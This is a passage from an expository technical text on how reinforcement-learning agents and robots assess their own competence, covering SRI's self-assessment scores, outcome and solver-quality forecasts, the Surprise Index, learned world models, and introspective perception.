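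Stochasticity, one of the two scores from 2023, concerns chance in the agent's surroundings. It requires an agent that has learned to model this chance. Some agents predict a range of possible next states and rewards, and the software measures how widely these predictions spread. Others estimate a whole distribution of possible totals for each action, not only an average, and the software then computes a dispersion *D* for each action. *D* is 0 if all the probability lies on one total, and 1 if half lies on the lowest total and half on the highest. The score is the average over all actions of

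1 − 4|*D* − 0.5|

The formula gives about 0.96 for an even spread over 51 possible totals, but it gives −1 for an even chance of the best or the worst total, the same score as for a certain result. An operator would probably want a warning about such a gamble, which this formula does not provide.

The other new score, familiarity, requires an ensemble of models that predict the next state:

familiarity = 1 − 2 × (average distance between the models' predictions)

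Each model learns from a different sample of the agent's experience, so the models tend to agree about common situations and disagree about rare ones. Some independent evidence supports using ensembles this way. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) found in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that ensembles tended to give more reliable signs of unfamiliar states than dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a single network.

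### Grouping StarCraft games by score

Sequeira and colleagues tested the first five scores on the StarCraft II task that SRI also used to study strategies. The army starts with one of two kinds of infantry, Marines or Marauders, and can gain tanks and aircraft by capturing buildings. Over 1,000 games with random starting conditions, the agent destroyed the base in 36 percent, lost its whole army in 25 percent and ran out of time in the rest. The agent gives separate orders to four types of unit, so the software computed confidence and riskiness for each type and as an average across types, for a total of 13 scores per step.

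The researchers then grouped the games using only these scores, not the results or the maps. They compared the games using dynamic time warping, which lines up similar stretches of two sequences even if one unfolds more slowly. The best grouping had eight clusters, but one contained a single game, so they analysed the second-best, which had seven. The table gives the average scores.

| What happened in the games | Value | Confidence | Goal conduciveness | Riskiness |
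|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders attacked the base or a building and failed | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Marauders won tanks, then the army wandered | −0.71 | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| Marines attacked an undefended base, or died attacking a building | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Marines won tanks, then died attacking another building | −0.69 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Marines captured both buildings and won tanks, then the army wandered | −0.65 | −0.25 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
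| Marines won aircraft, which destroyed the base | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the Marines died (three games) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The games divided mainly by whether they began with Marines or Marauders, so the agent's behaviour depended partly on the starting infantry. It also depended on aircraft. In games with tanks, the agent's estimates of value and its confidence were low, and the researchers concluded that it had not learned to use tanks well. It did little with them in these games, so its estimates matched its behaviour.

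The scores were less useful for Marines without reinforcements. One cluster combined games in which the Marines attacked an undefended base with games in which they died attacking a building. These games probably ended very differently, but their average confidence was 0.31, close to the 0.36 of the games the agent won with aircraft. Confidence would have given an operator little warning of the deaths.

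Average incongruity stayed between −0.01 and 0.01 in every cluster. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, incongruity was high when the agent received aircraft or the enemy received reinforcements, but these moments were rare. The score is therefore better for picking out single moments than for describing whole games.

### Which parts of the game drove the scores

An operator who sees a low score also needs to know its cause. Sequeira and colleagues described each step with 529 readable features, such as the distance to the base and the health of each army. They trained a separate model, made of many small decision trees, to predict each score from these features. They then used Shapley values, as BAE did with MindfuL's topics, to calculate how much each feature contributed to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

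The Shapley value of feature *i*, out of *n* features, is

φᵢ = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*)]

The sum runs over every group *C* of the other features, |*C*| is the number of features in *C*, and *v*(*C*) is the prediction when only those features are known. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a bill together and none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

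In the StarCraft games, the distance to the base, the health of both armies and whether the agent was attacking the base influenced value most. The researchers also examined single moments, such as a sudden drop in the agent's confidence in its aircraft around step 85 of one game. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the base while the ground units attacked some enemy Marauders, and the Shapley values pointed to the same events. The researchers suggested keeping ground units out of fights once the army has aircraft, or changing the rewards and retraining the agent.

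The models predicted most scores well, but this test was probably too easy. The researchers chose 80 percent of the steps at random for training and tested the models on the rest, so most test steps had near-identical neighbours from the same game in the training data. Even on this test, goal conduciveness and incongruity were hard to predict, and the researchers left them out. The number of training steps looks wrong. Both papers give about 1.3 million, but 80 percent of the steps from 1,000 games averaging 160 steps each would be only 128,000.

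A more basic limit is that these Shapley values, like MindfuL's, explain estimates, not performance. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek had shown the difference in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), using the example of an agent on a small grid that should always move north. Its true expected reward is 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either in the upper row, or 8.5 on average. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the predicted reward from 8.5 to 8, so the row has a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would move north and earn 8 whether or not it could see its row, so seeing the row contributes nothing to its performance.

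Beechey and colleagues instead measure how an agent's expected reward changes when it has to act without a feature. This is closer to what an operator wants to know about a broken sensor. It also takes a lot of computation, because 20 features form more than a million groups. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation by using a sample of the groups.

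### A video game and a hopping robot

Sequeira and Gervasio repeated the analysis on two standard tests. In Breakout, an Atari game, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Hopper, it controls three joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Only the Hopper agent supported all seven scores. The Breakout agent lacked the ensemble needed to compute familiarity, and the StarCraft agent lacked the models needed for the two newer scores.

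For Breakout, the researchers divided 1,000 runs, each ending with a lost life, into five clusters. One contained early failures with low scores. Another contained late failures with only a few bricks left, and it had the lowest average value. In a third, the agent broke through the sides of the wall and let the ball destroy the bricks from above. This cluster had the highest value, consistent with its high game score. But all 70 of its runs had the same score and length. Within another cluster, all 63 runs also matched each other in score and length. The 1,000 runs therefore contained far fewer than 1,000 independent examples.

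The Hopper agent performed very well, yet its average confidence was only −0.8. Its confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot makes little difference. An operator who mistook low confidence for incompetence would have stopped a capable machine, as with the robot choosing between two equally good roads.

Neither SRI paper tested the scores on users, although both describe insights that the scores could give them. Sequeira and Gervasio intended the software for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, and alerts for ordinary operators were still only planned. An earlier SRI study had shown people video clips chosen using related scores.

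### When the agent is sure and wrong

Almost every number in these formulas comes from the agent's own training. Value and goal conduciveness depend on the value network, confidence and riskiness depend on the policy network, and stochasticity depends on what the agent has learned about randomness in its environment. An error in any of these can make the scores based on it wrong. Familiarity comes from separate models and may indicate that the other scores are unreliable, but the software does not compare it with rewards either. Only incongruity includes a reward the agent actually received.

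The Go program KataGo shows how badly an agent's estimates can fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. In the games it lost to this opponent, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the opponent captured a large group of its stones. KataGo's developer later added games of this kind to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new opponent that still won 56 percent of its games against a strong setting of the program.

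SRI's value score would have been close to its maximum through most of such a game. Incongruity would not have helped much, because a Go program receives its reward only at the end, and each step is consistent with the one before as long as the estimate stays near 99 percent.

Incongruity also may not reveal a constant error. If the truck's value network overestimates every state by 300, the error changes incongruity by only (0.9 × 300 − 300) / 2,000, or −0.015 per step, until the run ends. The full error appears only over a whole run. Multiplying each step's unscaled incongruity by the matching power of γ and adding the results cancels the intermediate estimates, leaving the discounted reward that the agent earned minus its first estimate. This sum would properly test the agent's forecast, but SRI's papers do not report it, and an operator could compute it only after the run.

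KataGo faced an opponent built to deceive it, so its failure may be unusually severe. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested agents without such an opponent. They let one agent control a simulated robot, then switched to another agent in the middle of a successful run. The robot often fell over under the second agent, and the researchers checked whether that agent's value estimate at the handover predicted the falls.

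The estimates were lower before failures than before successes, but how much lower depended on the robot. In one set of Hopper runs, the average estimate was 337 before failures and 355 before successes, a difference of 5 percent. The agents then earned 45 percent less reward in the failed runs. With a simulated humanoid, the estimate was 103 before failures and 305 before successes, a much clearer warning. However, the humanoid agents' estimates averaged 590 for states from their own runs, so the agents were also pessimistic about many unfamiliar states they could handle.

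### Using the estimates to ask for help

Later researchers have tested whether an agent can use the quantities behind confidence and riskiness to decide when to hand over control. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks that differed from their training and an expert that could take over for a penalty. Some agents called the expert when their action probabilities were too even, and others when the two highest were too close. Across 19 environments, no method was best in more than three, and calling the expert at random often did as well as more complicated rules.

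The researchers also trained controllers to decide when to call the expert, this time with access to the expert and the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, controllers that saw the agent's surroundings did better than those that saw only its internal features or action probabilities. Agents trained only to do a task apparently learn little about when they will fail, or at least little that is easy to extract.

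Some evidence supports using action probabilities. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020), Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues used how evenly the probabilities were spread across actions to detect states that an agent had not met in training, and this worked reliably in the environments they tried. But as with MindfuL's alerts, an agent will not necessarily fail in an unfamiliar state.

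A more recent test comes from robots that follow written instructions. Their models usually learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards, but many also assign a probability to each possible movement. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) compared these probabilities with success on simulated tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. The probabilities were most informative about halfway through a task. Near the end, when a robot may be confident in its next movement even though it has already knocked over the bottle, confidence in failed attempts was again close to confidence in successful ones.

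In *CalVLA* (2026), Godwin trained such a model on the results of its own attempts, so that its confidence would be higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. Godwin measured how often a failed attempt received a higher risk score than a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5, the original model scored 0.45, and the retrained one scored 0.74. But the average success rate on 100 test cases fell from 58 to 55 percent, perhaps because the training also changed the robot's movements.

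Leaving the robot's model unchanged avoids that risk. Godwin also trained a small separate predictor on the original model's internal features. It scored 0.64, and the test was too small to show that the retrained model was better. *VLAConf* (2026) likewise uses an unchanged model's internal features and calibrates the result against successes and failures. Godwin's methods need records of both successful and failed attempts, and collecting those with a physical robot can be expensive or dangerous.

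## Predicting a task's outcome by simulating it first

A simulator can produce thousands of successes and failures without damaging a robot. Israelsen and colleagues use simulated runs in their Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework. Before a task, the machine runs its policy many times in a world model, a program that predicts what follows each action. It then compares the results with a standard a person has set. The dispatcher gets a forecast for the whole delivery before the truck leaves.

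### Five factors

The framework has five factors, and each asks about a different part of the machine's decision-making:

- expected outcome: do the likely results meet the standard?
- solver quality: is the planning algorithm good enough for this task?
- model quality: does the world model match what the machine observes?
- alignment with the user's intent: did the machine turn the request into the right goals?
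- past experience: how did this machine, or a similar one, do on similar tasks?

Israelsen and colleagues worked out scores for the first two, which need little more than simulated runs and their rewards. The other three are harder to score because they concern choices people made before planning began.

Engineers can judge model quality by comparing a machine's traces with its transition model, but a truck has no traces before its first trip on a new road network. Alignment depends on whether the rewards rank results as the user would and whether the model includes everything the user cares about. Existing methods for inferring people's preferences could help with the first, but the researchers knew of no method for checking the second. Past experience may involve facts that the model can't represent. In the researchers' example, high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to give up chases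 early or to wait in ambush. A truck might learn this from another truck's trips, but someone would still have to decide how much this information should change the forecast.

### From simulated runs to an outcome score

The value function gives only an average, so the outcome score treats good and bad results separately. Let *z* be the result of one run, *z*\* the threshold for an acceptable result, and *f*(*z*) the distribution of results across the simulations. The score starts from two quantities:

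*U* = ∫ (*z* − *z*\*) *f*(*z*) d*z*, over results above *z*\*

*L* = ∫ (*z*\* − *z*) *f*(*z*) d*z*, over results below *z*\*

*U* grows with the chance and size of results above the threshold, and *L* does the same for shortfalls. The ratio *U*/*L* can be anything from zero to infinity, so the researchers put its logarithm through an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1:

outcome score = 2 / (1 + e^(−*k* log(*U*/*L*))) − 1 = (*U*ᵏ − *L*ᵏ) / (*U*ᵏ + *L*ᵏ)

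The constant *k* sets the steepness of the curve, and is 1 in what follows.

Suppose again that the doughnut truck gets through four times in five, with every run ending at the fourth step. Without discounting, the total reward is −300 + 1,000 = 700 for a delivery and −300 − 1,000 = −1,300 for a capture. With a threshold of 0, any delivery that takes no more than ten steps on the road is acceptable. *U* is then 0.8 × 700 = 560, *L* is 0.2 × 1,300 = 260, and the score is 300/820, or 0.37. If an urgent order raises the threshold to 500, *U* falls to 160, *L* rises to 360 and the score drops to −0.38, although the truck would drive as before.

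The score is not a probability, and machines with the same score can have different chances of failure. A machine with an equal chance of landing 25 points above the threshold or 5 below it scores two-thirds. So does a machine with a five-in-six chance of landing 10 above and a one-in-six chance of landing 10 below, although the first machine fails three times as often. If every run beats the threshold, the score is 1, however narrow the margin. When only success or failure matters, Israelsen and colleagues suggest using the ratio of the two probabilities, which would give the truck a score of 0.6. A dispatcher would probably find the plain success rate of 80 percent easier to use.

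The researchers also tested the score on different road networks, using the best possible policy for each. On a typical network, the gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of 10,000 simulated runs, so the score was negative. Networks with more escape routes gave higher scores.

### Is the task hard, or is the planner poor?

A low outcome score may come from a difficult task or a bad plan. The truck that used an unfinished policy scored −1 on roads where a finished policy did well. Solver quality is meant to distinguish these two causes.

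Israelsen and colleagues compare the machine's planner with a "trusted" planner that gets more computing time or memory than the machine has on the road. The best possible policy would be the ideal comparison, but a machine that had this policy would simply use it. Running the trusted planner for every new task would take too long, so engineers run it in advance on example tasks and train a surrogate model to predict its rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. For the doughnut truck, the researchers used 341 random road networks and two neural networks, one to predict the average reward and one its spread.

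Before a new delivery, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction. The method treats both sets of rewards as bell curves, with means *μ*₁ (the truck's planner) and *μ*₂ (the trusted planner) and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂. The Hellinger distance *H* measures how little the curves overlap, from 0 for identical curves to 1 for no overlap:

*H*² = 1 − √[2*σ*₁*σ*₂ / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)] × exp[−(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / 4(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)]

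Two narrow curves may not overlap even though their means differ by a trivial amount. The method therefore scales *H* by the gap between the means relative to *R*, the range of rewards in the example tasks:

*M* = ± *H* × √(|*μ*₁ − *μ*₂| / *R*)

solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5*M*))

*M* is positive if the truck's planner has the higher mean. A solver quality of 1 means the planners are equally good, a value near 0 means the truck's planner is much worse, and a value near 2 means it is much better. If the truck averages 100, the trusted planner averages 400, both standard deviations are 500 and *R* is 3,000, then *H* is 0.21, *M* is −0.066 and solver quality is 0.84. The published formulas reverse the sign of *M* and divide it by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5, which contradicts the paper's explanation and examples.

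The bell curves fit the truck's rewards only roughly, because the rewards have two peaks, one for deliveries and one for captures. The paper acknowledges this but reports that the approximation often works well enough.

The researchers tested planners that look a set number of steps ahead. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as a trusted one that looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, those that looked seven or ten ahead did badly. A planner that works well for a truck in a small town may therefore need a warning before the truck goes to a city. However, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83 on the larger network, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead. The researchers suggest that the latter detected enough danger to delay the truck, which lost them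 points.

These two tests compared simulated rewards directly. Another test used the surrogate and varied how reliably the truck moved as intended. When it moved as intended only a quarter of the time, a planner that looked three steps ahead slightly outperformed the trusted planner, which looked eight ahead. A good score against the trusted planner therefore does not prove that a plan is good.

### Results that are not rewards

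An operator may care about craters hit or packages delivered rather than a total reward. Generalized Outcome Assessment lets the user sort results into ranked classes, numbered from worst to best, and choose the lowest acceptable class, *z*\*. The ratio becomes

*U*/*L* = Σ (*z* − *z*\* + 1) *P*(*z*) / Σ (*z*\* − *z*) *P*(*z*)

The upper sum, *U*, covers classes from *z*\* upwards, and the lower sum, *L*, covers the rest. The extra 1 gives some credit to results that only just meet the standard. Suppose the classes are never (0), late (1), on time (2) and early (3), with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the user wants the package on time. *U* is 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1 and *L* is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is *U*/(*U* + *L*), or 0.73.

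*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) would label this "good confidence", with "very good" starting at 0.75. The paper's printed formula leaves out the logarithm, so it could never give a score below 0.5, although the labels start at 0. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) describes a robot that ran 100 simulations per task and used similar labels on the scale from −1 to 1. When *U* is four times *L*, the score is 0.8 ("very good") on the first scale but 0.6 ("good") on the second. Operators would need to know how their own robot's labels are defined.

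### Updating the forecast during the task

A forecast made before departure can quickly become outdated, for instance if debris falls on the route. Repeating the simulations at every step would keep it current but could take too much computing power. In 2023, Conlon and colleagues developed an event-triggered version that repeats the simulations only when the robot observes something unlikely under its model.

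It measures this with the Surprise Index, the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed:

SI(*e*) = Σ *P*(*x*), over every *x* with *P*(*x*) < *P*(*e*)

Despite its name, the index is low when an observation is surprising. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will see 0, 1, 2 or 3 craters with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. If the robot sees two, the only less likely outcome was seeing three, so the index is 0.02. This is below a threshold of, say, 0.05, so the robot reassesses its chances. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and the robot keeps its existing forecast.

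The whole algorithm has 16 lines:

- Line 1: take in the world model, the task, the outcome thresholds and the surprise thresholds.
- Line 2: simulate the task from the starting state, which gives a range of predicted states for every time step.
- Line 3: store these predictions.
- Line 4: compute the Generalized Outcome Assessment.
- Line 5: report it to the operator.
- Line 6: start the task, and repeat the remaining lines at every time step.
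- Line 7: observe the current state.
- Line 8: look up the stored predictions for this step.
- Line 9: compute the Surprise Index for each monitored quantity and keep the lowest.
- Line 10: check whether it is at or below the threshold.
- Lines 11 to 14: if so, simulate the rest of the task from the current state, replace the stored predictions, compute a new assessment and report it.
- Lines 15 and 16: otherwise, continue.

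The index can trigger a reassessment when nothing surprising has happened. If the model gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 craters a probability of 0.25 each, none is less likely than the others, so every observation scores 0 and triggers a reassessment. A count that the model correctly predicted with certainty also scores 0. Including the probabilities of the observed value and any ties in the sum would fix this, but seeing two craters in the first example would then score 0.10 and no longer trigger a reassessment.

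Looking at each quantity separately can also miss odd combinations. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, note that a joint index is usually impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of observations. They derived an exact formula for measurements that follow a joint bell curve with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*:

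SI(*y*) = 1 − *F*(*ε*), where *ε* = (*y* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*y* − *μ*)

*F* is the cumulative chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each number in *y*. Suppose that craters and dust usually occur together, with a correlation of 0.8, and the robot sees craters 1.5 standard deviations above the prediction and dust 1.5 below it. Each reading alone has an index of 0.13 and triggers nothing, but the joint index is about 0.00001. Ratheesh and colleagues applied their formula to a simulated spacecraft whose learned policy had to keep it in orbit, and used the index to check how well the spacecraft followed its intended path.

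### The delivery simulations

Conlon and colleagues tested their algorithm on the simulated delivery robot that had trained without craters or dust. The robot could choose among three destinations and detect obstacles up to ten squares away. One version picked a destination at random. Another simulated the trip to each one at the start and headed for the one with the best assessment. A third did the same, but when the number of craters or patches of dust in view had a Surprise Index below 0.05, it reassessed and could change its destination. Each version made 100 attempts on maps that stayed the same and 100 on maps where the obstacles moved at step 10 without any signal to the robot.

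On the unchanged maps, both versions that used assessments made significantly more deliveries than the random one and did not differ from each other. On the changing maps, the version that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the others.

In a second experiment, the researchers added obstacles at step 10 and removed them at step 30 in 100 runs, and did the reverse in another 100. The robot's reported confidence differed significantly between the two sets of runs at the start and after each change. The method could therefore detect when a task became easier as well as when it became harder, which matters to an operator deciding when to return control to a robot.

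The first experiment does not show how much the Surprise Index contributed. The robot that reassessed could change its destination after seeing new obstacles, while the others could not. A robot that repeated its simulations at every step, or at random times, might have made just as many deliveries. Comparing it with the event-triggered version would have shown how much computing time the index saved and whether it missed anything important. In 2024, Conlon and colleagues examined how different thresholds affected the method's accuracy and the amount of computation it needed, and also tested it on a real robot.

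The simulations were also favourable because the robot's world model matched the environment, including its rules of movement, except that it lacked some obstacles. The experiment therefore tested whether the robot could cope with an outdated map, but not whether it could cope with an incorrect model of its own movement.

### When the world model is wrong

The main objection to predicting a task's outcome by simulation is that the forecast is only as good as the world model behind it. Running more simulations reduces sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the model. If a robot succeeds in 80 percent of simulated runs, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.4 with 10,000. But if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one and the true success rate is 60 percent, the extra runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

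Part of Israelsen and colleagues' reply is that an operator should trust the outcome score only if solver quality is good, and trust both only if model quality is good. They also call for comparing forecasts with what happens. They require only that the model be good enough for the task.

This is a reasonable answer when the machine can observe the problem, but it has limits. Line 11 of the event-triggered algorithm repeats the simulations with the same model. In the delivery experiment this was enough, because the robot could add the new obstacles to its map. If a damaged wheel makes a robot slip more often than its model predicts, its position may well trigger a reassessment, but the new forecast will still use the old rate of slipping unless a person or another program corrects the model. The delivery robot monitored only craters and dust, so it might not have noticed a damaged wheel.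 Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

### Learning the world model from data

Engineers often cannot write an accurate world model by hand, so Acharya and colleagues trained a neural network on recorded runs in which the machine acted at random. Because the data was not tied to one policy, the model could later simulate any policy from a given starting state.

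The researchers' network is a recurrent variational autoencoder. "Recurrent" means it carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it draws random numbers and combines them with the current state, the action and its memory to produce the next state. Because the draws differ, repeated simulations give a range of results. During training, another network, called an encoder, learns to link the random numbers to what happened in the recorded runs. The researchers discard the encoder after training.

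In one test, a simulated arm had to push a ball to a target. From 100 simulated runs, the researchers derived the statement "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds" and estimated a 4 percent chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second. The memory was useful when they varied the arm's strength without including it in the model's input, because the model could infer the strength only from the results of earlier pushes.

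The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. Across 1,000 starting conditions, their model scored 0.088 on the ball task. A network that always predicted a single future scored 0.162, and a network without memory that predicted a bell curve at each step scored 0.199.

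This model accounted for randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty) but not for uncertainty due to limited data (epistemic uncertainty). Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) tried to separate the two in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*. They trained an ensemble of recurrent networks to show where data are scarce. They then trained an autoencoder on the differences between recorded runs and forecasts, each made by a network picked at random from the ensemble. The final forecast adds a difference simulated by the autoencoder to a network's prediction. The table gives the Brier scores from both papers.

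| Task | 2022 model | Bell curve, no memory | 2023 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (2022) | 0.145 | 0.218 | – |
| Pushing a ball (2022) | 0.088 | 0.199 | – |
| Pushing a ball, more data (2023) | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.072 |
| Pushing a ball, less data (2023) | 0.439 | 0.539 | 0.061 |
| Simulated drone, more data (2023) | 0.272 | 0.712 | 0.190 |
| Simulated drone, less data (2023) | 0.327 | 0.782 | 0.245 |

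The 2022 design did well in its own paper. A year later, on a similar task with different noise and a different definition of success, it did worse than guessing 50 percent every time. A good score on one version of a task is therefore weak evidence of how well a design will do on the next. The 2023 design was clearly better, but with less data its forecasts for the drone were hardly more accurate than guessing. The drone carried a hidden payload that varied in weight, as a delivery drone might.

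### Video models that expect success

Acharya and colleagues' models predict short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds. Newer world models generate video of what a robot's camera would see after each action. According to the 2026 survey *Robotic Video World Models*, researchers now use these models to estimate a robot's real success rate before deployment, although errors accumulate over long predictions.

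The estimates can rank policies well. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the model, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.88. But a high correlation doesn't mean the rates are accurate. A model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's real success rate would correlate perfectly and still mislead an operator. Some other models in the comparison showed successes that never happened, which made their forecasts much too high.

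Small physical details cause some wrong predictions. The model in *WMPO* (2025) correctly predicted that a misaligned square block would not fit onto a stick, but in another case it missed the block getting stuck in the last frame. Such errors were rare in that project's validation data but common in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), where four publicly released models often predicted something like success for actions that had failed in reality.

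That paper traces part of the problem to a lack of failures in the training data. To add some, the researchers altered the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts, carried out the altered actions and trained the models on the results. On a real robot arm, a model trained further on successes alone produced success-like predictions for 90 percent of failures. Training with the altered actions reduced that to 33 percent, so a dispatcher would still get no warning of about a third of failures.

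A model can also get the success rate right but the failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven models with a conventional simulator or a real robot. Even the model that best tracked success rates did not reliably predict how a robot would fail, at what stage, or which conditions would turn success into failure. Getting those conditions wrong is serious for a competence report, because an operator may send the robot into conditions it cannot handle.

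*GreenWAM* (2026) suggests that such forecasts are more useful in ordinary scenes than in altered ones. Its robot policy chooses actions and generates video of the expected result. The researchers reviewed 20 failures in each kind of scene. In the ordinary scenes, the policy had correctly predicted 19 of the failures, such as never releasing a block, but had acted anyway. A program that checked the predicted video against the task could have stopped the robot in time, although a review of failures alone cannot show how many false alarms it would raise. In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from errors in perceiving the scene. Sometimes the prediction did not match what happened, and sometimes the policy correctly predicted that it would pick up an object, but the object was the wrong one.

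## Robots that learn to predict errors in their own vision

A simulated forecast can also fail because the robot misjudges its surroundings. If its vision system places a wall three metres too far away, the simulated run will look safe, but the robot will hit the wall in the real one. Introspective perception is meant to catch such errors by adding a second learned model that predicts, from raw sensor data, where the vision system will go wrong.

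This can work because recognising a difficult image is often easier than interpreting it. A photograph may be too dark to measure distances from, but a small program can still detect that it is dark.

### Judging the image instead of the answer

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) introduced a general failure predictor called ALERT. The researchers ran an existing vision system on a set of images and recorded how well it did on each. They trained a standard statistical model to predict that result from 14 general features of the image, such as its colours and textures. ALERT uses only the image, so a robot can skip a bad frame before spending time interpreting it.

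Zhang and colleagues argue that engineers often cannot use what a program learns about a vision system's failures to prevent them. Knowing that a system has mislabeled parts of a street scene does not reveal the right labels, because there are an enormous number of ways to label every pixel. Other vision systems find the shape of a room by geometry and have nothing to train, so they cannot be trained to avoid their failures.

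ALERT predicted the vision system's errors much better than chance. The system's own confidence was often a better predictor, and adding the two scores worked better than using either alone. ALERT had a clear advantage when the system had to describe categories missing from its training, such as new kinds of animals. The researchers had trained ALERT on this kind of failure, which the system's own confidence did not reflect.

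They also measured how much the warnings helped, giving 1 point for a right answer, taking away half a point for a wrong one and giving 0 for no answer. A system that used ALERT to decide when to answer scored up to seven times as many points as one that always answered. The paper reports that 65 percent of the answers counted as right, but this must be a slip, because always answering would then score 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points per image, and even perfect warnings could raise that only to 0.65. If 65 percent of the answers were wrong, always answering would score only 0.025, and a sevenfold gain would be possible.

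Daftry and colleagues applied the idea to a small drone that flew through a forest using one forward camera. The drone's software estimated depth from the images and sorted 78 possible flight paths into safe and unsafe ones. During training flights, a pair of stereo cameras supplied a better depth map. The researchers scored each image by the share of paths the one-camera system had sorted correctly, and trained two neural networks on 50,000 images to help predict that score. One network took still images as input, and the other took the motion between them.

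When the predicted failure score exceeded 0.5 in flight, the drone interrupted its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds, without turning, to get better images. With these warnings, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to step in. This result was partly due to the manoeuvres, which the researchers designed by hand for known problems such as overexposure and fast rotation.

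Daftry and colleagues tested their predictor on recorded images with three depth systems. For each one, it identified bad depth maps better than the system's own uncertainty did. The least accurate system's uncertainty was hardly better than chance. These results conflict with those for ALERT, probably because a system's confidence is less informative when the system is less accurate. Both papers recommend combining the two signals when a robot has time to compute them.

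### How a robot labels its own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues needed images labeled with correct answers, which people usually have to provide. Daftry's stereo cameras removed the need for people to label the images. Sadegh Rabiee and Joydeep Biswas developed this approach into a general method, first at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and then at the University of Texas at Austin. The Texas group's part in CAML was to study how robots can build "competency models of their perception algorithms", according to UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning*.

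Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, mounted a Kinect depth camera on a wheeled robot that normally found obstacles by stereo vision. In a fleet, only a few robots would need the extra camera, and only while they gathered training data. The labeling program takes a grid of points on the ground ahead and checks with each system whether there is an obstacle within 10 centimetres of each point. Comparing the two results gives every point one of four labels:

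| | Stereo: free ground | Stereo: obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera: free ground | Correctly free | False obstacle |
| Depth camera: obstacle | Missed obstacle | Correctly detected |

The program then cuts out the piece of the camera image around each point and stores it with its label. About 1.4 kilometres of driving produced six million pieces. A neural network learned to predict the label from the piece of image alone. The network can therefore show a planner which part of the view is unreliable, and whether the likely result is a needless stop or a collision.

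The network's accuracy, averaged over the four labels, was about 90 percent. It rose above 96 percent when the researchers left out the 30 percent of cases the network was least certain about. When they grouped the predicted errors by the network's internal features, they found two main causes: reflections or glare, and dark strips at the foot of walls. Retraining the network for a different stereo method also worked. In one scene, it correctly predicted that the first method would fail on a blank wall but the second would not.

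In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas put the method in a general form. A vision system's estimate at time *t* is the true value plus an error:

*x̂*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ, where *e*ₜ ~ φ(*z*ₜ, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *z* stands for the sensor data and *y* for any earlier estimates the system uses. The error distribution φ depends on both, so it can be wide for a shiny floor and narrow for rough brick. The second model learns to predict φ from *z* and *y*.

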